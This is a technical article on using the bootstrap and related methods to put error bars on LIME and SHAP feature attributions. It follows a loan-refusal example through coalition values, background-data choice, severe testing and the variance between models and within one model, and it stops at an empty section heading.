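# Bootstrap checks on local explanations of model predictions: stability, scope and cost

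## Local explanations and the bootstrap

A local post-hoc explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction in a single case ("local") and is produced after training, without changing the model ("post-hoc"). Most such explanations give a number for each input feature. Two of the most popular methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), usually run the model on many altered copies of the case and summarise the outputs. They normally give no margin of error for their numbers, and the bootstrap, a general statistical method, is one way to supply it. The bootstrap draws repeatedly from the sample already in hand to estimate how much a number computed from that sample would change with another sample.

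A bank might score loan applications with a simplified model that uses only two features, annual income and existing debt. The model gives one applicant a 0.70 probability of default, compared with an average of 0.30 for earlier customers, and the bank turns her down. A local explanation attributes 0.25 of the 0.40 difference to her debt and 0.15 to her income. Her application is the explained input, each of these two numbers is an attribution, and the procedure that produces them is the explainer. This kind of explainer needs only model calls, not access to the model's inner workings. Each call evaluates the model on one input, and the number of calls largely determines how much computation an explanation takes.

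### LIME

A model that is complicated overall may be nearly linear close to one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* to build LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one only near the input being explained. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes what the default software does with tabular data in enough detail to follow its steps in the loan case.

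LIME first cuts the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The applicant falls into the lowest quarter for income and the highest for debt. LIME then generates the perturbation sample, the set of altered copies. For each copy, it picks a random bin for every feature, then draws a value within that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. It samples each feature separately, so a copy may have a combination of income and debt that no real customer has. The current LIME documentation gives defaults of 5,000 copies for tables and 1,000 for images. The R version also defaults to 5,000, according to the manual that tidymodels hosts. The model then runs once on each copy, so one applicant takes 5,000 model calls at the default for tables.

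Next come the weights. LIME records for each copy $i$ a row $z_i$ of ones and zeros: one where the copy shares the applicant's bin, zero where it doesn't. If $k_i$ features fall in a different bin, the copy gets the weight

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{k_i}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\nu$ is the kernel width. The documented default is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so about 1.06 here. A copy in the applicant's own bins on both features counts fully, a copy that differs on one counts 0.64, and a copy that differs on both still counts 0.41. The kernel width therefore settles how large a region the explanation describes.

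A list of two hundred coefficients would explain little, so LIME also limits the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. The software now selects features differently by default. Its default limit for tables is ten features, and at that setting it fits a regression on all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. For limits of six or fewer, it adds features one at a time. When a model has only two features, none need to be dropped.

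What remains is a weighted linear regression. LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \left(f(x_i) - \beta^\top z_i\right)^2,$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's output on copy $i$ and $n$ is the number of copies. (The software adds a small ridge penalty, a term that shrinks the coefficients slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg found that it makes virtually no difference at the default sample size, unless the kernel is narrow.) The coefficients are the attributions. They are easy to misread: the number beside debt is not an effect per extra pound owed. When the kernel is very wide, the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive reduces to a difference of two averages, the model's mean output for copies with debt in the top quarter minus its mean output for all other copies.

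### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP starts from a definition of what the attributions ought to be and only then asks how to compute them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the definition from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The members here are the $d$ features. A coalition $S$ is any subset of them, and its worth $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and all the others take values from elsewhere. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

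$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the full set of features. The square bracket is what feature $i$ adds on joining the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features line up in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average contribution of the feature over all possible orders of arrival.

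For the loan there are four coalitions:

| Features with the applicant's values | Average predicted risk $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0.30 |
| income | 0.40 |
| debt | 0.50 |
| income and debt | 0.70 |

Income adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.40) and 0.20 if it comes after debt (from 0.50 to 0.70), for an average of 0.15. Debt adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. Together, low income and high debt raise the risk by 0.40, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value splits this extra 0.10 evenly between the two features.

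The two attributions add up to exactly 0.70 − 0.30, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input gets zero, and that a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They show that, among explanations that are sums of one number per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. They criticise LIME because its weights and penalty are chosen by rule of thumb, and the resulting coefficients can break the first or third condition.

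The replacement values come from background data, a set of reference rows that the user supplies, often a selection of the training data. To obtain $v(\{\text{income}\})$, the explainer keeps the applicant's income, substitutes the debt of each background customer in turn and averages the model's outputs. This treats the features as independent, which Lundberg and Lee adopt as an approximation. Their own definition averages only over customers whose income matches the applicant's.

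Twenty features already form more than a million coalitions, and each of them needs a run over the background rows. Hence the approximations. One of them, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, describe, draws $m$ random orders of the features and averages the contributions over those alone, at $md+1$ model calls. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced for models of any type, rests on a less obvious fact: the Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. In the form given by Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, the explainer draws $n$ coalitions at random, with the probability of a coalition proportional to

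$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

It computes $v(S)$ for each coalition and fits a linear model to the results. The intercept is fixed at $v(\emptyset)$, the value for the empty coalition, and the coefficients must sum to the total difference, here 0.40.

The two-feature case shows that this works, and also where it can go wrong. The explainer can draw only two coalitions, income alone and debt alone, with equal probability. Income alone gives a coefficient of 0.10 and debt alone gives 0.20. These sum to 0.30, but the constraint requires 0.40, so least squares splits the missing 0.10 evenly and gives 0.15 and 0.25, the Shapley values. If the explainer draws just three coalitions and happens to get income twice and debt once, the regression fits the income coalition more closely, and the attributions become 0.133 and 0.267 even though the applicant and the model are unchanged.

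With two features, sampling coalitions is unnecessary. The R package *kernelshap* computes all coalitions by default for up to eight features, and beyond that it combines exact calculation with sampling. The Python package's default is 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of features, according to the current SHAP documentation. For a model with twenty features, that makes 2,088 coalitions, so with 100 background rows, explaining one applicant's refusal takes about 209,000 model calls. Since version 0.47.0, the package also keeps only the top ten features by default.

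TreeSHAP does not sample coalitions, but it works only on decision trees and on models built from many of them. A tree has finitely many leaves, each with a constant output. Whether a coalition leads to a particular leaf depends only on the few features tested on the path to it, so the coalitions fall into a manageable number of groups, and an algorithm can add up their contributions leaf by leaf. A forest is a sum of trees, so its Shapley values are the sums of the trees' Shapley values. Two runs on the same applicant, model and background data therefore give the same attributions, apart from rounding. The attributions still depend on which rows supplied the averages. The *kernelshap* manual states the same condition for its own exact values, which hold "with respect to the selected background data".

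### The bootstrap

A statistic is any number computed from a sample by a fixed rule, such as a mean, a median or a regression coefficient. Its sampling distribution gives the values it could take across different samples and the probability of each. The standard deviation of that distribution is the standard error. In the three-coalition regression above, the sampling distribution of income's attribution has four values, 0.10, 0.133, 0.167 and 0.20, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the standard error is about 0.029.

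The sampling distribution is usually unknown because it depends on a population that nobody has observed in full. In 1979, the statistician Bradley Efron proposed using the sample in place of the population. His method, the bootstrap, draws $n$ values with replacement from a sample of $n$ values, so some appear more than once and others not at all. (Drawing without replacement would only reorder the original sample.) It computes the statistic on this resample to get one replicate, and repeats the process $B$ times. The spread of the replicates around the original estimate approximates the spread of the estimate around the true value.

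Suppose the figure of 0.40 for income alone came from only six background customers. The explainer kept the applicant's income, filled in the six debts and got these predicted risks:

0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.41, 0.48, 0.63.

Their mean is 0.40. One resample might be 0.31, 0.63, 0.31, 0.48, 0.22, 0.41, with a mean of 0.393. Another, 0.35, 0.35, 0.22, 0.41, 0.22, 0.31, has a mean of 0.310, and a third, 0.63, 0.48, 0.63, 0.41, 0.35, 0.48, reaches 0.497. The bootstrap estimate of the standard error is simply the standard deviation of the replicates,

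$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat\theta^{*}_{b}-\bar\theta^{*}\right)^2},$$

where $\hat\theta^{*}_{b}$ is replicate number $b$ and $\bar\theta^{*}$ the mean of all replicates. Six values allow 6⁶ = 46,656 equally likely draws, few enough to go through every one. The standard deviation over all of them is 0.053. The textbook formula for the standard error of a mean gives 0.058; the bootstrap figure is lower because it divides by 6 where the textbook divides by 5, a difference that fades quickly as samples grow.

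The textbook formula is enough for a mean, so the bootstrap is unnecessary there. It is useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, because the procedure is the same for any statistic.

The replicates also give a 95% percentile interval, which is the range left after removing the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of them. With $B$ = 1,000, its ends are roughly the 25th and 975th replicates in sorted order. For the six risks, the interval runs from 0.300 to 0.508. It extends slightly further above 0.40 than below because of the one high value, 0.63. An interval of the form "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" is symmetric, so it would not show this difference.

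The 95% describes the procedure, not this one interval. If the bank repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with six new background customers, the coverage rate would be the share of intervals that contain the true value, which here is the average over all customers from whom the six were drawn. A 95% interval should have a coverage rate close to 95%, but this isn't guaranteed, and with six observations a percentile interval tends to be too narrow. Increasing $B$ doesn't fix this, because more replicates only reduce the noise in the bootstrap's own simulation, and the sample still has six customers.

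### Attributions as statistics

LIME's output is a statistic. The sample is the set of 5,000 copies with their model outputs and weights, the recipe is the weighted regression, and the population is every copy that LIME could have drawn. The output also has a true value to estimate. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, for a bounded model and without the ridge penalty, the coefficients settle around a fixed vector as the number of copies grows, and they give its formula. With a finite number of copies, the coefficients can vary noticeably between runs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 copies per run and the lasso choosing five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed from run to run. These runs show that the output is a draw from a distribution, but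 they are weak evidence of how unstable today's default is, because they used a fifth of the current default number of copies and an older selection rule.

For KernelSHAP, the sampled units are coalitions. Covert and Lee show that its estimates converge to the Shapley values as the number of coalitions, $n$, grows. For their unbiased variant, they prove that the error approaches a normal distribution with variance proportional to $1/n$, so halving the standard error takes four times as many coalitions. The original estimator is harder to analyse this way because the same random draw enters its formula in two places, once inside a matrix inverse. They therefore measured its error over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income dataset and found that nearly all of it was variance rather than bias. This suits the bootstrap, which estimates variance well but, at least in its basic form,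 cannot detect a systematic error that every replicate shares.

The bootstrap is usually applied to a sample that is expensive to enlarge, such as a poll of voters, but an explainer generates its own sample and can always generate more if someone pays for the model calls. In this literature, "bootstrap" can therefore mean either drawing new samples or resampling one. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted 500 simple models around one input and plotted the mean and standard deviation of their coefficients. They call this bootstrapping, but they drew 200 new points for each model. A bootstrap in Efron's sense would have drawn 200 points once and resampled them.

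Background rows are also a sample, and the example with six customers shows that an explanation can depend on which rows are drawn. A full bootstrap would redraw the customers and recompute every coalition value that depends on them. Even with the other three values held fixed, moving $v(\{\text{income}\})$ from 0.300 to 0.508, the ends of its interval, raises income's attribution from 0.10 to 0.204 and lowers debt's from 0.30 to 0.196. At the upper end, income replaces debt as the main reason for the refusal.

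## The argument that explanations need error rates

If a different draw of six customers can make income the main reason for a refusal, the bank and the applicant need some way to judge how far to rely on the explanation. Watson (2022) argues in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that they should treat it like a scientific hypothesis and believe it only after a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. He says LIME and SHAP come with no such test, and suggests the bootstrap as a partial remedy, though he warns about the computation it requires.

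### Explanations as causal claims

Watson starts with a question that a refused applicant might ask, which is why the model gave this output and not another. He takes the form of a good answer from the philosopher James Woodward. An explanation has to describe the model at least approximately correctly, name feature values that suffice to produce the output, and name some change to those values that would produce a different output. In Watson's example, a model diagnoses a rare disease in a patient who has no symptoms. If the model does not diagnose it in an otherwise identical patient with a lower heart rate, heart rate is a cause of the prediction.

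Attributions fit this account less well. The bank's figure of 0.25 for debt is an average over the debts of many background customers and over the orders in which the features can be added, so it does not correspond to any particular change that would have got the loan approved. Watson still counts it as a causal claim, because it is meant to measure how much the output depends on debt.

The claim is about the model, which may be wrong about people. Heart rate may be only a proxy for a biological mechanism that nobody measured, and Watson complains that users often expect an explanation of the disease when the software can only explain the diagnosis. Resampling the explainer's own sample can't turn one into the other, because every replicate queries the same model.

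### Severe tests

The standard of belief comes from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. Her severity principle holds that a result supports a claim only to the extent that the test was capable of finding the claim's flaws and didn't find them. Watson writes this down for a claim about a single number $\mu$. The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that $\mu \le 0$, and the alternative $H_1$ is that $\mu > 0$. A statistic $d(x)$ measures how strongly the data $x$ disagree with $H_0$, and the test rejects $H_0$ when $d(x)$ reaches a critical value $c_\alpha$. Then $H_0$ passes an $(\alpha, \beta)$-severe test if two conditions hold:

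- **S1:** $d(x) < c_\alpha$, so the data do not reject $H_0$.
- **S2:** if $H_1$ were true, the test would reject $H_0$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.

Here $\alpha$ is the probability of rejecting $H_0$ when it is true, and $\beta$ is the probability of failing to reject it when $H_1$ is true. S1 alone is a weak requirement, since a test that never rejects $H_0$ would satisfy it.

Suppose the bank uses a fuller model that includes the applicant's age, and assures her that age did not raise her score. The explainer gives age an attribution of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, and its errors are roughly normal. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the test rejects the bank's claim if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, which is 0.033. The estimate is lower, so S1 holds. S2 depends on how large an effect the bank wants to rule out. (Taken literally, $H_1$ includes effects barely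 above zero, which no test detects much more often than $\alpha$, so $\beta$ only makes sense for an effect of a stated size.)

| True attribution of age | Chance of rejecting the bank's claim, standard error 0.02 | Same, standard error 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 26% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 80% | nearly 100% |

With the larger standard error, the bank has fairly good grounds to say that age added less than 0.05, but poor grounds to say that it added less than 0.02. Sampling roughly sixteen times as many coalitions would reduce the standard error to 0.005 and the critical value to 0.008, so the same estimate of 0.01 would count against the bank. If the explainer prints only "0.01", the applicant can't tell which situation she is in.

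Watson would also accept Bayesian probabilities, as long as the procedure is likely to detect errors when they exist.

### What LIME and SHAP leave out

Watson complains that the popular software doesn't test the effects it infers, estimate the uncertainty of its output or mark the region in which an explanation applies. He names exceptions, including anchors, a later method from LIME's creators that returns if-then rules. Each rule must hold with a chosen minimum probability near the explained input, and the method searches for rules that cover as many cases as possible.

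The standard error formula for coefficients in ordinary linear regression doesn't carry over directly to LIME, mainly because of feature selection. LIME picks the features and estimates their coefficients from the same perturbed copies of the input, and the formula ignores the picking. Watson thinks that the unusual sampling, the kernel weights and the penalties rule out easy formulas, but this is overstated. LIME's kernel weights are known numbers, and its default ridge penalty barely changes the result. For SHAP, Covert and Lee had already proved in 2020 that the errors of their KernelSHAP variant approach a normal distribution.

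Watson discusses the bootstrap in two sentences. He writes that it could help to estimate the uncertainty of local explanations but would substantially reduce their efficiency, which is "arguably one of their greatest selling points", and that the problem could grow with the number of predictions to explain. He gives no timings. The computing time also depends on what the bootstrap resamples, which he doesn't specify.

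Suppose the bank explains $N$ refusals with $n$ model calls each and wants $B$ replicates. Running the explainer again on fresh samples takes another $NnB$ calls. Cached resampling resamples stored model outputs, so it takes no new calls, only $NB$ small regressions. A refit bootstrap resamples the training data and retrains the model $B$ times, regardless of the number of refusals, and then also takes the $NnB$ calls. Watson is right that the work grows with the number of predictions in all three cases, but with cached resampling the added work may be small.

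### Errors that a standard error misses

Watson doesn't think that standard errors would be enough, because they don't cure misspecification, the mismatch that remains when a simple form such as a straight line describes a model that doesn't have that form. Let $t$ be the difference between a customer's debt and the applicant's, in some convenient unit, and suppose that the model's output varies with debt as $f(t) = t - t^3$. A least-squares line fitted evenly over the range from $-r$ to $r$ has the slope

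$$1 - 0.6\,r^2.$$

For $r = 0.5$ the slope is 0.85, so more debt means more risk. At $r = 1.29$ it is about zero, and at $r = 2$ it is −1.4. With enough copies, the standard error of each slope can be arbitrarily small. Watson borrows a figure from Wachter and colleagues that shows the same effect on a curve, where one prediction gets a positive, negative or zero weight depending on the width of the window. He proposes to examine how each attribution and its standard error change with the radius.

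This criticism applies better to LIME than to SHAP. A Shapley value has no neighborhood radius, although Watson describes both methods as ways of computing a tangent to the model near the explained input. The two attributions in the loan case add up to the full 0.40 however curved the model is. They do not show that 0.10 of it comes from low income and high debt together, and sampling more coalitions would not show this either.

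He also expects standard errors to widen when features are strongly correlated, as they do in ordinary regression. That would help an auditor who suspects that a model uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Bootstrapping LIME's perturbation sample would not produce these wider standard errors, because debt and income are uncorrelated among the perturbed copies even if they are correlated among real customers. The correlation can only affect the standard errors if the bank retrains the model on resampled customers and the new model switches from one of the two features to the other.

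### More queries, or a conversation

Since the bank can query its model whenever it likes, it may not need statistical inference. Watson grants that causal questions about a model are easy to answer if the model stays the same, gives the same output for the same input and costs little or nothing to query. The bank could then add copies until the attributions stop changing. For tree models, TreeSHAP eliminates the error from sampling coalitions.

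The objection is right about the explainer's sampling error when the model is fast to query, because nobody needs a significance test for an error that another second of computing would remove. But checking whether the attributions have stopped changing is already a rough way of estimating their standard error, and the bank may as well estimate it properly. Extra queries also don't add customers to the background data or the training set, so they don't reduce the error that comes from the limited size of those samples.

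Another objection comes from Watson's own article, which also argues that the field wrongly treats explanation as a product when it is a process. In his example, the patient wants to know what he can do about his disease, the doctor wants to recognise it in others, and each will have further questions. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* goes further and defends the field for putting intelligibility ahead of completeness and even realism. If an explanation is meant to start a conversation, its error rate may seem irrelevant.

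An applicant's next question depends on the last answer she was given. If she hears that debt was the main reason, she will ask how much she has to repay. An explanation computed with different background customers might have led her to ask about her income instead. Watson grants that his demands on explanations may occasionally be incompatible, but he also complains that one-off explanations overstate confidence in outputs that may be unstable.

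Dialogue makes error rates harder to supply, because giving several explanations per refusal multiplies the computation and gives the bank more chances to find a convenient one. Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, compares this "explanation hacking" to p-hacking, which is running many analyses and reporting the one that comes out significant. She cites work by Zhou and Joachims on how a search through many factors can justify almost any decision. If twenty independent checks each have a 5% chance of turning up a spurious reason, the chance that at least one does is 64%. A bootstrap interval around the explanation the bank shows does not adjust for the other nineteen checks.

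### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would have people use a model they can read instead of auditing explanations of a black box. She argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any imperfect explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't be sure which kind of case they have.

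An explanation can mislead even when it closely matches a model's predictions. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in her data, so an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well by using race, which the model doesn't use. She also rejects the assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 inputs, and she reports that a model with three short rules is just as accurate.

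Rudin objects that a black box with an explanation leaves two models to troubleshoot. A bootstrap adds a further procedure that can go wrong, which is a serious challenge to the case for error rates. But her argument about how often an explanation agrees with the model applies only to explanations that imitate the model. The Shapley values for one applicant make no predictions about anyone else, so they have no rate of agreement with the model. Rudin suggests calling many of these outputs "summary statistics", and a summary statistic can have a standard error.

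Readable models need error rates too. In her blog post *The AI/ML Wars*, for which she consulted Watson, Mayo (2022) finds it far from obvious that interpretable models are easier to validate. A commenter pointed out that decision trees and rule lists are easy to follow but don't replicate across repeated datasets. The commenter also thought that explanations are better viewed as estimates than as hypotheses to test, and Mayo replied that estimates need to pass with severity too.

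Others would test the model and do without explanations. Mayo quotes two articles on AI in health care that call for clinical trials of AI systems instead of explanations, and *Beyond Explainability* (2025) also argues for validation, partly because an explanation can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Grote (2023) cautions that claims about a model's performance do not transfer to new settings in the way that trial results for a drug do. Even after a successful trial of a bank's model, a rejected applicant would not know why the bank refused her.

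### A claim to attach the error to

A severe test needs a definite claim. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that attributions make one. They define an explanation as a statistic of a function,

$$F(f, \mathcal{D}, x) \in \mathbb{R}^k,$$

which takes a model $f$, a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an input $x$ and returns a short list of numbers. LIME and SHAP fit the definition, and so do measures of fairness and robustness. Such a statistic has an interpretation if it puts an intuitive idea into formal terms and the relation between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations pass, because they answer the question of what would have to change for a different prediction. Anchors pass too.

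Bordt and colleagues find no such clarity in feature attributions. These methods are all meant to show which features are important, yet they give very different answers, so they can't all be formalising the same idea. Lundberg and Lee might reply that only the Shapley value meets their conditions, and Bordt and colleagues do think that deriving a formal concept from required properties is a good way to justify it. But these conditions mostly govern how the attributions must add up and respond to changes in the model, so a further argument is needed to show that Shapley values measure what an applicant means by "important".

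The paper doesn't discuss error bars on attributions, but it implies that an interval for "the importance of debt" means nothing until someone says which quantity it estimates. LIME's coefficient for debt and SHAP's attribution measure different things, so a bootstrap could put a narrow interval around each, and the intervals might not overlap even if neither method is in error. Even when the quantity is stated, people may misread the interval, as Bordt and colleagues expect from the long record of mistakes with p-values and confidence intervals.

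Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, also want explanations to be testable, though they reason with Bayesian probabilities and are mainly interested in what a model can reveal about the world. One of their cases shows how a definite claim can be tested. Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise images of tumours and mapped the regions that most influenced its output. The network might have been responding to cancerous tissue or merely to bright pixels. The team compared the maps with the results of a second experiment that stained tumour regions, and found them consistent with cancerous tissue. Resampling the first experiment could not have distinguished between the two possibilities, because the map could be perfectly stable in either case.

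### Questions for measurement

Watson reports no measurements, although several steps of his argument can be tested empirically. Whether a formula can replace the bootstrap depends on how closely its standard error matches the spread across fresh runs, at default settings and with feature selection included. The cost depends on how many replicates a usable interval needs, and on whether replicates from stored outputs give the same interval as replicates from new model calls. If they do, the bank avoids most of the expense Watson expects. Testing the point about misspecification requires comparing how much an attribution changes when the region changes with how much it varies between samples from the same region. Where the region makes the larger difference, extra replicates only refine the estimate of the smaller error.

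## Why one prediction can get different explanations

Suppose the bank explains the same refusal twice and gets 0.25 for debt the first time and 0.19 the second. The explainer may have made too few model calls, the two sets of background customers may have differed by chance, or someone may have retrained the model in between. A standard error for the attribution means little unless the bank states what it resampled and what it held fixed.

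| What changes | What stays the same | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed copies or coalitions | Model, applicant, background data | How far the attribution may be from its value with unlimited model calls |
| Background rows | Model, applicant, population that supplies the rows | Whether another sample of customers would give the same reasons |
| Training seed | Training data, training method, applicant | Whether the reasons depend on chance during training, such as the starting weights |
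| Training sample | Training method, applicant | Whether the reasons would survive a different set of past customers |
| The applicant's own data | Model, explainer settings | Whether similar applicants get similar reasons |

KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition that is neither empty nor full, rather than drawing at random, if its budget exceeds the number of such coalitions, as *RelShap* (2026) notes from the code. That number is $2^d-2$ for $d$ features, or 1,022 for ten. With a smaller budget, according to *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), it starts with the smallest and largest coalitions and then draws the rest at random, sometimes even when the budget would still cover every coalition of the next size.

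Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise on a random forest trained on census data to predict income. He froze the forest and re-ran both explainers with new seeds for 120 people. KernelSHAP's attribution for age typically moved by 0.0003 between runs, in units of probability. LIME's coefficients have different units, but as a share of a person's total attributions, its figure for age moved about five times as much. (KernelSHAP had the more generous budget, with 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows against LIME's 5,000 copies.)

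Patel then rounded everyone's age to the midpoint of one of three equally wide bins. KernelSHAP's attribution for age moved by a median of 0.0215, or 59 times its run-to-run noise, while the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people. He shows that, for KernelSHAP, rounding this way is identical to explaining the original forest for a person with the rounded age, against background rows with rounded ages. The explanation changed because the forest received different inputs, so sampling more coalitions would not have restored the original explanation.

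Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give a definition for this last kind of change. The SHAP values of an input $x_0$ are locally stable in a region $U$ if

$$|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x_0)| \le \varepsilon_j \quad \text{for every feature } j \text{ and every } x \in U,$$

with a tolerance $\varepsilon_j$ for each feature. They plot a heart patient together with the 50 most similar patients in the data, and the attributions for age come out positive for some and negative for others, even among patients of nearly the same age. None of this has to be an error. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus an average, so they can only be steady across a region where the model's output is fairly steady too.

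### The deployed model and its possible replacements

Redrawing coalitions or background rows helps show what the deployed model does, while retraining on new data or with a new seed shows what models trained the same way would do. An applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her is asking about the deployed model, so it doesn't matter that another model might have given her debt a different weight. A researcher who wants to learn about borrowers in general needs the retraining check. The applicant may need it too if she spends a year paying off her debt before reapplying, because the bank may have retrained its model by then.

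The law of total variance shows how the two are related. Let $\hat\phi$ be the attribution that the explainer reports for debt and $M$ the trained model, and let both vary at random. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi \mid M)\bigr] + \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi \mid M]\bigr).$$

The first term is the variance within one model, which comes from explaining the same model repeatedly and is averaged over the models that training might produce. The second is the variance between models, which is how much their attributions would differ if the explainer's own noise averaged out.

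Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 within a model and 0.10 between models. The total is

$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.10^2} \approx 0.102.$$

With four times as many perturbations, the explainer's standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the total to

$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.10^2} \approx 0.1005.$$

Quadrupling the model calls has reduced the bank's total by about 1.5%, but it has halved the error for a question about the deployed model. If the two figures were reversed, with 0.10 within and 0.02 between, quadrupling the perturbations would reduce the total from 0.102 to 0.054. A bank that reports only the total can't tell which of these cases applies.

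To separate the terms, the bank has to explain each retrained model several times. If it averages $R$ runs per model, the variance of those averages is the between-model variance plus $1/R$ of the within-model variance. It can estimate the within-model part from the repeated runs and subtract it. The same formula splits the within-model variance further into background rows and coalitions, and the between-model variance into training data and training seed. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) uses this kind of nested design on a problem outside model explanation. It samples cooperative games, then random orders of the players within each game, and finds that most of the variance comes from which games are drawn.

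*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compares five model seeds with five explainer seeds for predictions about students in four online courses. Changing the model seed altered the importance scores much more than changing the explainer seed, which had almost no effect in two of the courses. These were counterfactual explanations, so the result may not hold for LIME or SHAP. The explainer seed can also matter more than the model seed, especially when the explainer uses few background rows.

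### How many background rows, and which ones

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a simple way to put an error on the choice of rows. Instead of averaging over the background data inside every coalition value, they explain the applicant's score against one background customer at a time. Each comparison has its own Shapley values $\phi(r_i)$, and the usual attribution is their mean over the $N$ customers. A mean has a textbook standard error, so a 95% interval is

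$$\bar\phi \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt N},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the single-customer attributions. If there are too many features for exact Shapley values, the explainer can pair each customer with a freshly drawn order of the features. The same formula then covers the error from both draws. Merrick and Taly preferred it to the bootstrap because it needs no further Shapley computations, although resampling the stored single-customer values wouldn't need any either.

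One test used a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from five features. With 100 reference rows, the attribution for the hour of day had an interval from −36 to 15 rentals, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set as the reference, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1 rentals. The official KernelSHAP software at the time displayed a warning if the user supplied more than 100 reference rows.

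A feature's mean attribution can be small, with a narrow interval around it, even when the feature has large attributions in individual comparisons. In over 60% of the single-row comparisons, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, but the positive and negative values nearly cancelled in the mean. Using more rows makes the mean more precise but doesn't remove the spread of the individual attributions, which reflects how differently the model treats different hours. Merrick and Taly therefore advise looking at the distribution before relying on the mean.

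Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested the SHAP documentation's suggestion that 100 random background rows are enough. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, using a database of 44,918 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 sets of rows and explained the predictions for 13,476 patients with DeepExplainer, a SHAP method for neural networks that doesn't sample coalitions. If variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows, going from 100 to 1,000 should cut it to a tenth. For age, the variance summed over patients fell from 153.3 to 11.2, but for heart rate it fell only from 26.7 to 5.2. Even with 1,000 rows, the overall ranking of features still varied, mostly in the middle. The study used one dataset and one network, so the recommendation to use as many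 rows as computing resources allow is better supported than any particular number.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) found the same sensitivity in time-series data. It fixed one test case in each of four datasets and redrew only the background set, ten times. KernelSHAP's attributions changed more than those of the other five methods, all designed for time series.

These experiments can't determine which population the rows should come from. Merrick and Taly explained a rejected loan application, first against all applications and then against accepted ones only. The attribution for the debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03, and those for income and credit score rose from 0.00 to 0.02. The 95% intervals were at most ±0.0007, so sampling error can't account for the difference. The two explanations answer different questions. The second addresses why the applicant was refused when others were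 accepted, which is probably closer to what the applicant wants to know.

Others see this dependence as a defect. *VARSHAP* (2025) changes the data only in a region far from the explained input and finds that SHAP's attributions for that input shift considerably, even though the model's behavior near the input stays the same. LIME's attributions barely change. The complaint is fair if the user expects a description of the model near one input. A Shapley value compares the input with a population, so it should change when the population does, but a user who sees only the attributions cannot tell which population was used.

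### Separate seeds for the model and the explainer

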